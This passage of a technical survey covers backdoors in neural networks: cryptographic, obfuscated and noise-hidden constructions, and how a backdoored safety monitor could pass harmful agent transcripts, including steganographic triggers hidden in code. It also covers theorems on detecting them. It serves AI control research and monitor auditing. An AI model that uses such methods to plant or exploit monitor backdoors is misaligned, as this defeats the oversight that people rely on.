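An undetectable backdoor can still give its owner little advantage over other people. Goldwasser and colleagues did not analyse whether someone without the key could find equally good adversarial inputs in these two networks. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that in the lattice-based network an outsider can efficiently find adversarial inputs at least as strong as those the key produces. They credit the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn and give no derivation.

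The network's formula suggests one reason. Changing a single input number by 1 shifts each ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ by a random amount of about 1, which is a whole cycle of the cosine. This changes all the features unpredictably, so the new sum should be about equally likely to be positive or negative. An outsider who tries a few such changes should soon find one that reverses the answer. The key holder in the example above changes 100 numbers by about 2 each to reverse it.

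The key to the ReLU network has a similar problem. With θ = 1 and λ = 2, the trigger triples the average output. Multiplying the whole input by 3 has the same effect, moves the input exactly as far, and requires no secret. With a weaker spike, multiplying the input increases the average output more than using the key does at the same distance. The key still has the advantage of changing only *k* of the input numbers.

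These comparisons matter less if the attacker cannot run the monitor. An outsider needs the weights, or at least some answers from the model, to find out which change works, whereas a key holder only has to add the key. A backdoor that gives no advantage to someone with full access would therefore still help an agent that has one chance to get a harmful transcript past a monitor it cannot query.

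To measure this kind of advantage, Bogdanov and colleagues define backdoor strength. Their own backdoor makes outputs closer together, so they compare distances between outputs:

strength = (smallest output distance an efficient outsider can achieve) / (largest output distance the key holder ever gets)

If the strength is above 1, the key gives its owner something that no efficient outsider can match.

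### A backdoor that unlimited computing cannot find

Bogdanov and colleagues then construct a strong, statistically undetectable backdoor for deeper networks that satisfy three constraints.

1. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix *A* of Gaussian numbers that training never changes. It is compressing, meaning that it turns *n* input numbers into a smaller number *m*.
2. The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz. If two outputs of the first layer are a certain distance apart, the final outputs must be neither much closer together nor much further apart than that.
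3. The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range.

Each of the three constraints has some precedent, but a network that meets all of them is unusual. Random compressing matrices are a standard way to shrink data while roughly preserving distances. Researchers sometimes impose the upper bound of the bi-Lipschitz condition to make networks robust, and pixel values are already whole numbers from 0 to 255.

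The key is a list *z* of *n* entries, each +1 or −1. The planter draws *A* and *z* together so that *Az* is almost zero. For any input *x*, the first layer gives nearly the same output for *x* + *z* as for *x*, because *A*(*x* + *z*) = *Ax* + *Az*. The later layers cannot enlarge the difference by much, so the whole network gives nearly the same output for both. Bogdanov and colleagues call such a pair of inputs a collision.

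Forcing *Az* to be tiny need not make *A* look unusual. There are 2ⁿ possible lists of +1s and −1s, and if the planter asks for a precision of around 2^(−*n*/*m*) in each of the *m* outputs, a random list meets the requirement with probability roughly 2^(−*n*). An honest Gaussian matrix will therefore usually have some suitable lists by chance, and the planter's matrix differs only in that somebody knows one of its suitable lists.

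The planter's procedure is twice as likely to produce a matrix with twice as many suitable lists. The central part of the proof shows that the number of suitable lists varies very little between Gaussian matrices when *m* is much smaller than *n*, so this bias barely changes the distribution.

The result bounds the total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks. This distance is the largest advantage any test can have, however much computing power it uses. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound is of order √(*m*/*n*). Bogdanov and colleagues also show that an auditor can nearly achieve this advantage by summing the squared weights. Fixing ⟨*a*, *z*⟩ for a row *a* of the matrix removes one direction in which the row could vary, so the squares in a row add up to about *n* − 1 on average instead of *n*.

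This guarantee limits even an auditor with unlimited computing power to a small advantage, but that advantage is not negligible, and a very simple test achieves much of it. With the lattice-based network, an efficient auditor's advantage is negligible, but an auditor with unlimited computing power would succeed.

The lattice assumption is also used differently, to establish the value of the key instead of undetectability. Bogdanov and colleagues prove, under the standard Learning With Errors assumption, that an outsider cannot efficiently find a collision anywhere near as close as the key holder's. An outsider who could do so could also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. Under this assumption, the strength is of order 2^(*n*/*m*), divided by √(*nm*) and by a factor for how unevenly the later layers stretch distances.

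### The theorem with numbers in it

If the input has *n* = 10,000 numbers and the first layer has *m* = 100 outputs, then √(*m*/*n*) = 0.1. If the distance were 0.1 and the network were equally likely to be honest or backdoored, no test could give the right answer more than 55% of the time. The omitted logarithm roughly doubles the distance, and the theorem does not give the constants, so 0.1 indicates only the scale.

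The sum of squared weights does worse than this limit. The backdoor lowers its expected value by 100, from a million, while its standard deviation is about 1,400, which gives an advantage of roughly 0.03. An auditor vetting a single monitor can't pool results across networks. If a vendor had backdoored many such networks independently, an auditor could pool them, but would need around 1,800 to move the average by three standard errors.

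On the other side, 2^(*n*/*m*) is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Dividing by √(*nm*) = 1,000 leaves a guaranteed strength of about 10²⁷. Later layers can reduce this because Bogdanov and colleagues use leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. With the usual constant of 0.01, each layer can reduce the strength by a factor of 100. If the weight matrices don't reduce it further, a network with ten layers still has a guaranteed strength of around 10⁷. At 14 layers, it falls below 1 and the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

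Ordinary computer arithmetic also limits the backdoor's strength. In an honest network of this size, adding *z* to the input would move each first-layer output by about 100. In the backdoored network, it should move each output by around 10⁻²⁸, and the proof assumes weights with enough digits for that. A weight stored in the common 32-bit format has about seven significant digits. Rounding 10,000 weights to that precision would be enough to make *z* move each output by roughly a millionth, unless the planter found a way to compensate. The backdoor would still be strong, but the two networks' responses to *z* would differ by a factor far smaller than 2¹⁰⁰.

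### What the experiments add

Bogdanov and colleagues tried their backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothes in ten categories. They trained a network to produce embeddings, lists of numbers meant to be close together for similar pictures. The first layer was a frozen matrix that reduced each picture's 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A simple classifier using the embeddings classified about 89% of test pictures correctly, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the network could still learn something under the three constraints.

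They then added an enlarged version of *z* to a picture of an ankle boot. The altered picture's embedding was much closer to the original's than another, randomly chosen ankle boot's was. To leave room for the change, they had to make all the pictures greyer, which reduced accuracy to about 86.5%.

The experiment shows that the trigger works, but the network is too small for the theorem to show that it is hidden. With *m* = 256 and *n* = 784, √(*m*/*n*) is about 0.57, and 2^(*n*/*m*) is only about 8, far less than its divisor, √(*nm*). Bogdanov and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and did not estimate the actual distance between the honest and backdoored versions.

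A separate test measured how well an outsider without the key could do against a single backdoored matrix with 100 inputs and 10, 20 or 30 outputs. The planted list gave an *Az* of length around 2 or 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Three methods for finding a competing list produced lengths no shorter than 0.03, 0.09 and 0.13 for the three sizes, which are hundreds of millions of times longer.

That margin is much larger than the theorem predicts, because the planter demanded far more precision than would occur by chance in honest matrices. At that precision, the backdoored matrices are no longer statistically close to honest ones. Bogdanov and colleagues think efficient tests might still fail to separate them, but they leave the question open. The evidence so far is that the rows of one such matrix passed a standard but weak test for Gaussian numbers. The planter also can't demand unlimited precision, because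 the lattice algorithm LLL recovers the planted list if *Az* is small enough. In trials with up to 50 inputs, LLL failed when *Az* was above a certain size.

### What a collision could do to a monitor

This backdoor leaves the monitor's output almost unchanged when *z* is added to the input, whereas the obvious backdoor would turn a high suspicion score into a low one. Adding *z* to a harmful transcript that has a high score therefore doesn't help an attacker get it past the monitor, because the score stays high.

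The attacker would instead have to start from a harmless input with a low score and make it harmful by adding *z*. The monitor would then give the harmful version the same low score. Bogdanov and colleagues mention using collisions this way, to create false negatives and false positives in sensitive systems. But in their construction *z* is random, and adding it raises or lowers every input number by 1. In a picture, that looks like faint noise. If the input numbers stood for words in a language model's vocabulary, adding *z* would replace every word with an unrelated one, turning a harmless transcript into nonsense rather than working malicious code.

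A monitor that compares embeddings is more exposed in principle. An operator might flag any new action whose embedding is close to that of a known attack, or skip review of any action whose embedding is close to that of an approved one. In the second case, an input that collides with an approved action would escape review. The attacker would still need *z* to make a useful difference between the two inputs, and the theorem does not guarantee that.

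A developer who trained a monitor this way could also use the backdoor legitimately, to prove that they trained it. They would reveal *z*, and anyone could use two queries to check how close the network's outputs for 0 and *z* are. Nobody else could have found a list that makes them so close.

### Undetectable relative to what

These guarantees compare a backdoored network with one produced by a chosen honest training algorithm. Goldwasser et al. and Bogdanov et al. both choose algorithms that fill the first layer with random Gaussian numbers and never change it. A buyer who had asked for a network with every layer trained would have reason to question a first layer of pure Gaussian noise, whether or not it contained a backdoor.

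A backdoor is easier to hide when a broader range of models counts as honest. Bogdanov and colleagues raise this point about *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, where even the honest models must contain deliberately scrambled circuits. An auditor who would not expect such circuits in an honest monitor can treat them as suspicious without contradicting the paper's theorem.

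An auditor cannot compare the weights with a trusted original here, because the planter acts before training begins and no original exists. In Bogdanov and colleagues' case, an honest run could have produced an identical file. Two developers could hold identical networks while only one of them knows a *z* that works, and an auditor could not tell from the weights which one it is.

The guarantees assume that the auditor did not supply the random numbers. An auditor who had chosen them in advance could recompute the first layer and check every entry, so the planter could not hide a key there. Disclosing the numbers afterwards is not enough, because Goldwasser and colleagues' proof covers an auditor who sees the numbers the planter claims to have drawn. A proof that the vendor ran the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data is not enough either, unless it also covers where the random numbers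 came from.

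## How far the impossibility proofs reach trained networks and language models

A monitor is usually a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, trained on a large amount of text and then fine-tuned on suspicious transcripts. The signature backdoor works on such a model but stays hidden only from an auditor who cannot read the weights. The backdoors that stay hidden even from an auditor who can read the weights need a layer of untrained random numbers, which a fine-tuned transformer lacks. To show that a monitor could hide a backdoor from such an auditor, a proof would have to cover weights that are all trained, text inputs, and a comparison with models that an honest vendor might ship. Several groups have tried to close this gap since 2024, but each has dropped at least one of these conditions or has not given a proof.

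### Cryptography attached to a language model

van Harskamp (2025), in *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models*, a master's thesis at Radboud University, put a signature backdoor on a real language model. The model was TinyBERT, a small transformer, in a version that reads two sentences and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how similar they are in meaning. A separate program beside it treated the last 256 characters of the input as a signature on everything before them. If the signature was valid, the program replaced TinyBERT's score with a 0 or 1 that depended on the last signed character.

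A backdoored monitor would work in much the same way, since it also turns text into a score. The checker added no measurable delay. A batch of sentence pairs took 0.46 seconds with it and 0.49 seconds without it. A second version used neural-network operations to do the checking so that it would look less out of place. That version took 3.24 seconds, including more than two seconds to hash the text.

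The thesis also tests Goldwasser and colleagues' two weight-based backdoors, but only on the toy task of deciding whether a point lies inside a circle. The network with random cosine features classified 99.3% of points correctly, and using the key reduced this to 6.6%. Random noise reduced it to 50.2%, so an outsider without the key could change about half of the answers on the first try. This supports the suspicion that the key to that network gives its holder little advantage. The ReLU network was only 54.6% accurate before anyone planted a backdoor, which is too low to show whether the backdoor works.

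A planter can also build the cryptography into the transformer itself. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes how Draguns and colleagues did this in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024) with compiled modules, which are blocks of weights computed from a program instead of learned from data. As with the signature backdoor, no efficient search can bring out the payload, even with access to all the weights, because working backwards from the cryptographic check is infeasible.

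The backdoor is unelicitable, but Eggen and colleagues note that it is not fully undetectable to someone who can read the weights. A monitor doesn't need a block of weights that computes a cryptographic function to do its job, so an auditor who recognised one could reject the model without seeing the payload.

### Hiding the checker with obfuscation

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* addresses this weakness. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same job but its code is very hard to understand. The proof uses a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, which takes a circuit, here a program made of AND, OR and NOT gates, and returns a scrambled circuit that gives the same output on every input. If two circuits have the same size and agree on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell which one a scrambled circuit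 came from.

This guarantee does not apply directly, because a backdoored circuit and a clean one give different outputs on triggering inputs. The planter gets around this with a pseudorandom generator (PRG), which stretches a random seed of λ bits into 2λ bits that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from truly random ones. The planter picks a secret seed *s**, computes *r* = PRG(*s**), and puts only *r* into the circuit. The low-order bits of each input can hold a seed *p* and a signature. If PRG(*p*) = *r* and the signature is valid, the backdoored circuit outputs the payload. Otherwise, it outputs what the clean circuit would.

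The argument that nobody can detect this goes as follows.

1. Suppose the planter had used a truly random string as *r* instead of PRG(*s**). No efficient auditor could notice the difference, since noticing it would mean telling pseudorandom bits from random ones.
2. There are 2^(2λ) strings of that length but only 2^λ seeds, so the probability that any seed produces a truly random *r* is at most 2^−λ. If none does, the backdoor can never activate, and the circuit agrees with the clean one on every input.
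3. The obfuscator then makes the two circuits indistinguishable, provided the planter has padded them to the same size.

An auditor may know exactly where such a string would be and still be unable to tell whether it was generated from a seed. The signature again stops someone who has seen one triggering input from making others.

To apply this to a neural network, the planter converts the network to a circuit, plants the backdoor, obfuscates the result and converts it back. An honest vendor must do all of this except plant the backdoor. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors* justifies that requirement on the grounds that vendors want to protect their training data and trade secrets. But it also describes its constructions as purely theoretical, and Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, call indistinguishability obfuscation impractical. While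 that remains true, a buyer loses nothing by refusing any monitor that contains obfuscated circuits.

Text has no low-order bits in which to hide a seed, so the extension to language models uses steganography, which conceals one message inside another. One function writes a string of bits into a prompt and a second function reads it back. In the paper's example, a dictionary lists common typos, and a correct spelling stands for 0 and a typo for 1. A 128-bit seed would need 128 words from the dictionary, about half misspelt. That would look strange in prose, but an agent that writes code has less conspicuous choices, such as spacing and variable names.

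The paper assumes that a suitable pair of functions exists. Its formal definition requires the second function to recover the bits but does not require the altered text to keep its meaning. An attacker needs both, because harmful code must still run after the attacker hides a seed in it. The language-model version also drops the signature, so anyone who learned the encoding could read the seed from one triggering prompt and write it into another. The paper leaves this problem to future work.

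In the general version, the payload is a complete second language model inside the same circuit as the honest one. Someone planting a backdoor in a monitor would need much less, since the payload could be a constant low score.

### Hiding a direction in added noise

Choudhary and colleagues avoid obfuscation and start from a trained image classifier, the kind of model a buyer might download. They alter only the fully connected layers at the end and leave the rest of the network unchanged, including the part that turns an image into a list of *d* features.

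The planter picks a secret direction *s* with about √*d* non-zero entries. They then optimise a faint pattern that, when added to a picture, moves its features along *s*. In each fully connected layer, they change some of the columns of weights. A column *w* becomes

*w̃* = *w* + η + ξ*s*

where η is Gaussian noise with variance τ² in every entry and ξ is a single random number with variance σ². The ξ*s* terms carry the signal from layer to layer, each with its own secret direction, and in the last layer the planter gives the largest ξ to the class they want.

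The noise η is needed only for the proof, which compares the backdoored network with a reference network that has only the noise, *w* + η. After subtracting *w* and dividing by τ, the auditor has a set of vectors that are either plain Gaussian or have extra variance σ²/τ² along a hidden sparse direction. Telling these apart is the sparse PCA problem, on which Goldwasser and colleagues' ReLU backdoor also depends. If the problem is hard, every efficient auditor's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider, though Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that it does not become negligible in the cryptographic sense.

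The proof holds even against an auditor who has the original weights. That auditor would see that someone had changed the file, but could not tell whether the change was noise alone or noise with a backdoor in it. They would not need to, because an honest vendor has little reason to add random noise to a finished model.

Choudhary and colleagues reply that the reference network classifies inputs just as the original does, so any sound detector must accept it. In their tests, the two agreed on between 97.2% and 99.97% of images. That standard is fair for a detector that judges only behaviour, but someone vetting a monitor can reasonably reject both networks. Eggen and colleagues raise the similar objection that the noisy reference is not a naturally occurring distribution of weights.

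The experiments cover three networks and three sets of pictures. On CIFAR-10, the average results over ten runs were:

| Network | Original accuracy | With noise only | With backdoor | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 80.2% | 80.0% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| Vision Transformer | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |

The accuracy figures weaken the claim of undetectability. The noise has almost no effect on accuracy, whereas the backdoor lowers ResNet-18's by 8.5 points here and by 9.1 on a set of house numbers. A clean ResNet-18's accuracy varies by only about 0.6 points between runs, so an auditor who knew what to expect could usually distinguish the backdoored network from the reference by accuracy alone. The guarantee therefore does not hold in practice for networks of this size, though this does not refute the theorem,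 which concerns layers that grow without limit. The Vision Transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches, comes closer to undetectability, losing at most 1.4 points on any of the three sets.

The researchers also ran three published detectors, including Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct a trigger. For each combination of network and pictures, they gave each detector ten backdoored networks and ten reference networks, and took the absolute difference between the fractions it flagged in the two groups. The average was 0.12, which they describe as close to the 0.0 expected from random guessing. But random guessing would also give an average above zero, because absolute differences average zero only if all of them are zero. With ten networks per group, a detector that flagged 30% of networks at random would average about 0.16. The detectors may therefore have been guessing,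 but the groups are too small to rule out a modest ability to detect the backdoor.

Fine-tuning on a small amount of clean data had uneven effects. After 20 passes through the data, the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time in two of the three CIFAR-10 networks. In the ResNet-18 trained on house numbers, the trigger's success rate fell from 80.4% to 3.1%.

Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether a suitable trigger exists for language. Their optimiser can make slight changes to pixels but not to words. Their proof that the signal gets through the layers also assumes ReLU, and Eggen and colleagues point out that many modern networks use smoother functions. The threat model assumes that the defender does not know which class the planter wants, but the auditor of a monitor does know.

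### Strengthening a direction the network has learned

Eggen and colleagues reason that a network that can tell ships from trucks must already have a direction in its activations that separates them. They find it by fitting a linear classifier to the activations for the two classes and taking the direction perpendicular to the boundary. They keep only its largest entries and call the result ν.

Before training, they add an extra linear layer just before the output. Afterwards they transform its weights *W*, whose variance is σ², to add variance θ along ν:

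*Ŵ* = (*L*/σ)*W*, where *LL*ᵀ = σ²*I* + θνν ᵀ

They then merge the extra layer into the output layer, which restores the original architecture. The finished file differs from the clean one only in its output layer. Finally, they optimise a faint pattern that pushes pictures of the first class along ν and into the second class.

The experiments covered 16 pairs of classes from CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images. The trigger succeeded on 85% to 98% of images in ResNet18 and on 87% to 100% in a Vision Transformer. The paper calls the loss of accuracy negligible. That is fair for the Vision Transformer, which never lost more than 3 percentage points, but ResNet18 lost at least 4 points in five of its eight tests and 9 points in one of them.

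The same triggered pictures often fooled the clean network too, so for some pairs of classes the backdoor added little to the network's ordinary weakness to adversarial examples. In the Vision Transformer, the trigger meant to make the network classify cars as trucks worked 91% of the time without the backdoor and 95% with it. But for one pair of blood-cell types, the backdoor raised the success rate from 0% to 89%. The researchers optimised each trigger against the backdoored network, so an attack designed for the clean one might have fooled it more often.

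Eggen and colleagues tested five defences and report that none neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable. Fine-pruning removes weights that are inactive on clean data and then fine-tunes the rest. One of the others clips large weights and another adds noise to all of them. The last two, Neural Cleanse and SmoothInv, are methods for reconstructing the trigger. When the loss of accuracy was limited to about 5%, pruning without fine-tuning, clipping and noise each left the trigger working more than 70% of the time in 14 of the 16 tests. The trigger's lowest success rate after any of the three was 35%. Neural Cleanse did not detect the backdoor in any of the 16 tests.

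These results show that the backdoor is hard to remove and its trigger hard to reconstruct, but not that the backdoor is hard to detect in the weights, because none of the five defences looks for extra variance along a direction. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that, with suitable settings, no practical test could find it. Trained weights already vary strongly in some directions, so an auditor might mistake the planted direction for a learned one.

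Goldwasser and colleagues' proof does not apply here, because nobody knows the distribution of trained weights and ν is not random. An auditor can estimate ν by fitting the same kind of linear classifier. The conjecture also assumes that the auditor cannot train clean models for comparison. The paper's discussion section refers to a formal guarantee, but its limitations section states that there is no proof.

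It also says only that θ should be small, without giving a range, and the experiments use 0.1, which may not be small. Suppose the extra 512-input layer in ResNet18 started with weights spread evenly between −1/√512 and 1/√512, a common default. Their variance would be about 0.00065. If training changed it little, adding 0.1 would multiply the variance along ν by about 150. Merging the layer into the output layer makes this increase harder to see, but whether merging hides it well enough is an open question.

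### What carries over to a monitor

Both image attacks alter only the end of the network. A team that downloads an open language model and replaces its final layers with ones that return a suspicion score would therefore remove the backdoor along with the altered weights. But a vendor who sells a finished monitor can plant the backdoor after training those layers. If the buyer then fine-tunes the monitor, none of the undetectability proofs guarantees that the backdoor will still work.

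| Construction | Model class | Assumption | Reference distribution | Proved or conjectured | Covers a fine-tuned transformer monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signature | Any, with query access only | Secure signatures | The same model without the checker | Proved | Yes, if the auditor can only query |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, cosine features | One random hidden layer | Lattice problems are hard | Gaussian first layer | Proved | No |
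| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU | One random hidden layer | Planted clique is hard | Gaussian first layer | Proved only in a weaker form than claimed | No |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deeper networks with a frozen, compressing first layer | None for hiding; lattice problems for the key's value | Gaussian first layer | Proved, with a small advantage left to the auditor | No |
| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors* | Obfuscated networks; language models if steganography works | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions | Honest models that are also obfuscated | Proved | Only if honest monitors are obfuscated too |
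| Draguns and colleagues | Transformer language models | The cryptographic check is hard to reverse | None | Unelicitable, but not undetectable | For eliciting, not for detecting |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Image classifiers with fully connected final layers | Sparse PCA is hard | The original model plus Gaussian noise | Proved, with an advantage that tends to zero | Not shown; no known trigger for text |
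| Eggen and colleagues | ResNet18 and Vision Transformer image classifiers | No practical test can separate the two weight distributions | Normally trained models that the auditor cannot sample | Conjectured | Not tested on text |

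## Theorems that favour the auditor

In the impossibility proofs so far, the auditor has no suspicious input to examine, and the planter can write weights, attach code or choose random numbers. The auditor does better if either condition changes. A defender who sees inputs as they arrive can often recognise a random trigger, and a planter who can only poison training labels cannot install a trigger rule that is too hard to learn.

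### A game with a random trigger

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines run-time detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. The models are functions that return 0 or 1, and they belong to a known class, such as all the monitors that one network architecture can produce with different weights.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution *D* of inputs and an original function *f* from the class.
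2. A random draw from *D* fixes the trigger *x\**.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f\** from the same class. It must disagree with *f* on *x\**, and it may disagree with *f* on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from *D*.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with a fresh random input or *f\** with *x\**. The defender must say which.

The defender gets the full description of the function and can draw more inputs from *D*, but never sees the other function. A defender who guesses at random wins half the time. In a monitor, 1 could mean "escalate", and *x\** would be a harmful transcript that *f* escalates and *f\** lets through.

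A backdoor can be much easier to detect once the auditor has a triggering input. The signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues is unelicitable, but once an attacker submits a triggering input, anyone with the code can run the signature check and see it succeed.

### Why the trigger has to be random

Christiano and colleagues explain the order of moves with a class of simple functions. Each returns 1 on a single string of *n* bits and 0 on every other, and *D* is uniform. If the attacker could choose *f* after seeing *x\**, they could pick the *f* that returns 1 only on *x\** and an *f\** that returns 1 only on some other random string. These two functions would disagree on just two of the 2ⁿ strings.

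In both cases, the defender then sees a function with a random special string and an unrelated random input. The two cases look identical, so even a defender with unlimited computing power can do no better than guess at random. The attacker has really removed a backdoor from *f* instead of adding one to *f\**.

With the proper order of moves, the attacker must commit to *f* before the random *x\** is drawn, so *x\** is almost certainly not *f*'s special string and *f*(*x\**) = 0. The backdoored function must then return 1 on *x\**, and the only function in the class that does is the one whose special string is *x\**. The defender wins almost every time by flagging any input on which the function returns 1.

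### The threshold

How well a defender can do in general depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the function class. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs with 0s and 1s, some function in the class gives those labels. The VC dimension *d* is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

For example, rules of the form "return 1 if the number is at least *t*" have *d* = 1. They can label any single number either way, but they cannot give 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger. Rules of the form "return 1 if the number is between *a* and *b*" have *d* = 2, because they can label two numbers in all four ways but cannot label three numbers 1, 0, 1 in order of size. A class with a higher VC dimension is more flexible, and a learner needs more examples to identify one of its functions.

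Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(*d*ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender's chance therefore approaches certainty exactly when ε is small compared with 1/*d*. The full proof gives constants: some defender always wins with probability at least 1 − 15*d*ε, and some attacker can hold any given defender to at most 1 − ½(*d* − 1)ε. Neither figure goes below ½.

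The attacker's half of the proof uses a set of *d* inputs that the class shatters, meaning that the class contains a function for every labelling of the set. Of these inputs, *d* − 1 have probability ε each and random labels, and the last has the remaining probability. The attacker can reverse the label of whichever of the *d* − 1 inputs becomes the trigger and leave the others unchanged, and the new label looks as random as the old one.

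### Learning a replacement and taking a vote

The defender needs to predict *f*'s output on the input without trusting the suspect function's output there. They draw *m* − 1 other inputs from *D*, label them with the suspect function, and use a learning algorithm to predict the label of the input in question. An algorithm by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth errs with probability at most *d*/*m* on a random input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and flags the input if most predictions differ from the suspect function's output.

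The sample has to be large enough to learn from but small enough that it usually misses the inputs the attacker altered. The proof sets the sample size *m* at about 1/(5ε), so each sample includes an altered input with probability at most one in five. Voting over many independent samples makes that source of error negligible, but it does not remove the learner's own errors, because the learner may get a difficult input wrong every time. These errors add at most 2*d*/*m* to the total error when the function is clean and 4*d*/*m* when it has a backdoor. These bounds average 3*d*/*m*, which is less than 15*d*ε.

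When ε is far below 1/*d*, *f\** must be an oddly shaped function, and a replacement learned from a limited sample will be more ordinary. Christiano and colleagues show that another way to smooth the function works almost as well. The defender draws one function at random from those close to the suspect function and compares their answers. This might take less compute in practice, since it need not involve training from scratch.

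### The bound for a monitor with a billion weights

*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post accompanying the paper, puts the VC dimension of a neural network at roughly its number of parameters. For a monitor with a billion weights, *d* would then be about 10⁹, and the constants give these limits:

| Share of inputs altered (ε) | Defender can guarantee at least | No defender can guarantee more than |
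|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹³ | 99.85% | 99.995% |
| 10⁻¹² | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 85% | 99.5% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 50% | 95% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 50% | 50% |

A 99% guarantee requires ε below about 7 × 10⁻¹³, or one input in 1.5 trillion. At that value, each vote needs labels for about 300 billion transcripts, and the proof requires roughly a thousand votes. The learning algorithm also takes exponential time. The theorem therefore shows that the defender could in principle get enough information, but it does not give a usable procedure.

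Ordinary testing can find common triggers and the theorem covers very rare ones, but there is a gap between them. A trigger that appears in one harmful transcript in a million would probably escape 3,000 tests, yet it is far too common for the theorem to apply.

The figure of 10⁹ may be somewhat low. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, prove that a transformer with *L* layers, *W* weights and inputs of *T* tokens has a VC dimension of at most order *LW* log(*TW*), and that some architectures nearly reach this bound. With 24 layers, a billion weights and 10,000 tokens, the bound is around 10¹², ignoring constants. Their transformers use hard attention, in which each position attends only to the highest-scoring positions. For the softmax attention that language models use, the known upper and lower bounds are much further apart. Dooley, Yang and colleagues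 (2026), in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, show that the VC dimension grows no faster than the fourth power of the input length, but the fastest growth they demonstrate by example is linear.

Both papers, however, allow weights of unlimited precision, and the finite precision of a real file gives a simpler limit. A class needs at least 2^*d* functions to shatter *d* inputs, and a billion 16-bit weights can take only 2^(16 billion) combinations of values, so *d* is at most 1.6 × 10¹⁰. At that value, a 99% guarantee would require ε below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. But networks often learn from far fewer examples than VC theory suggests, and the accompanying post points out that the defence would benefit from this too, since it consists of learning.

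### If the planter picks the trigger

The guarantee fails if the attacker can choose the trigger. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that the attacker can look for two functions that agree almost everywhere and use an input on which they disagree. In the example with one special string, *n* = 100 gives ε of about 10⁻³⁰ and *d* = 1. By the theorem, the defender would almost certainly win against a random trigger, but can only guess if the attacker picks both functions after seeing the trigger.

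Someone planting a backdoor in a monitor normally chooses the trigger, such as a year, a code comment or a signature. The trigger may also never occur in ordinary transcripts, in which case it doesn't come from *D*. The theorem fits a narrower case, in which someone edits a trusted monitor to let through one particular transcript that they had no part in choosing.

Learning a replacement might still help against a chosen trigger. Ordinary transcripts would not train the replacement to treat the planter's comment as special, so it might escalate the harmful code. But the theorem does not bound its errors on such an unusual input, and the two monitors would also disagree for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

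### Defenders with limited computing power

Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time defender can win with any desired confidence, provided ε is smaller than some inverse polynomial. Every class that an efficient algorithm can learn from random examples is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use that algorithm in the vote. The converse is false, because a suitable collection of random functions is trivial to defend even though learning one of them is infeasible. Any two functions in the collection disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an *f\** close enough to *f*.

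Efficient defence is impossible for the class of all polynomial-size circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker uses a keyed pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, and lets *f* be an obfuscated circuit that computes it. After *x\** is drawn, the attacker "punctures" the key so that it works on every input except *x\**, writes the wrong output for *x\** into the circuit, and obfuscates the result to get *f\**.

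If the attacker had written in the correct answer, the circuit would agree with *f* everywhere, and obfuscation would make the two indistinguishable. The defender also cannot notice when the wrong answer replaces the correct one, because without the full key both look equally likely. A polynomial-time defender can therefore do only negligibly better than guessing, even though *f\** differs from *f* on a single random input.

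Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient method can defend every monitor. But the honest function in this proof is obfuscated and gives answers that look random, and a buyer would reject a monitor for either reason.

Decision trees allow a much faster defence than learning and voting. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about the input's bits until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. When inputs are uniformly random, a leaf reached after *k* different questions receives a fraction 2^−*k* of them. Suppose the trees have at most *s* leaves and the defender tolerates an error rate of δ. The defender evaluates the suspect tree once and flags the input if its leaf receives a fraction of at most δ/*s*.

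A clean tree rarely sets off this alarm, since its leaves of that size together receive at most *s* × δ/*s* = δ of the inputs. A backdoored tree usually does. The two trees give different answers on every input that reaches the same leaf as *x\** in both, and such inputs can make up at most ε of the total. At least one of the two leaves must therefore be deep, and it is probably the backdoored tree's. With 1,000 leaves and δ = 1%, the alarm goes off at 17 questions, and the guarantee holds for ε below 10⁻¹⁰.

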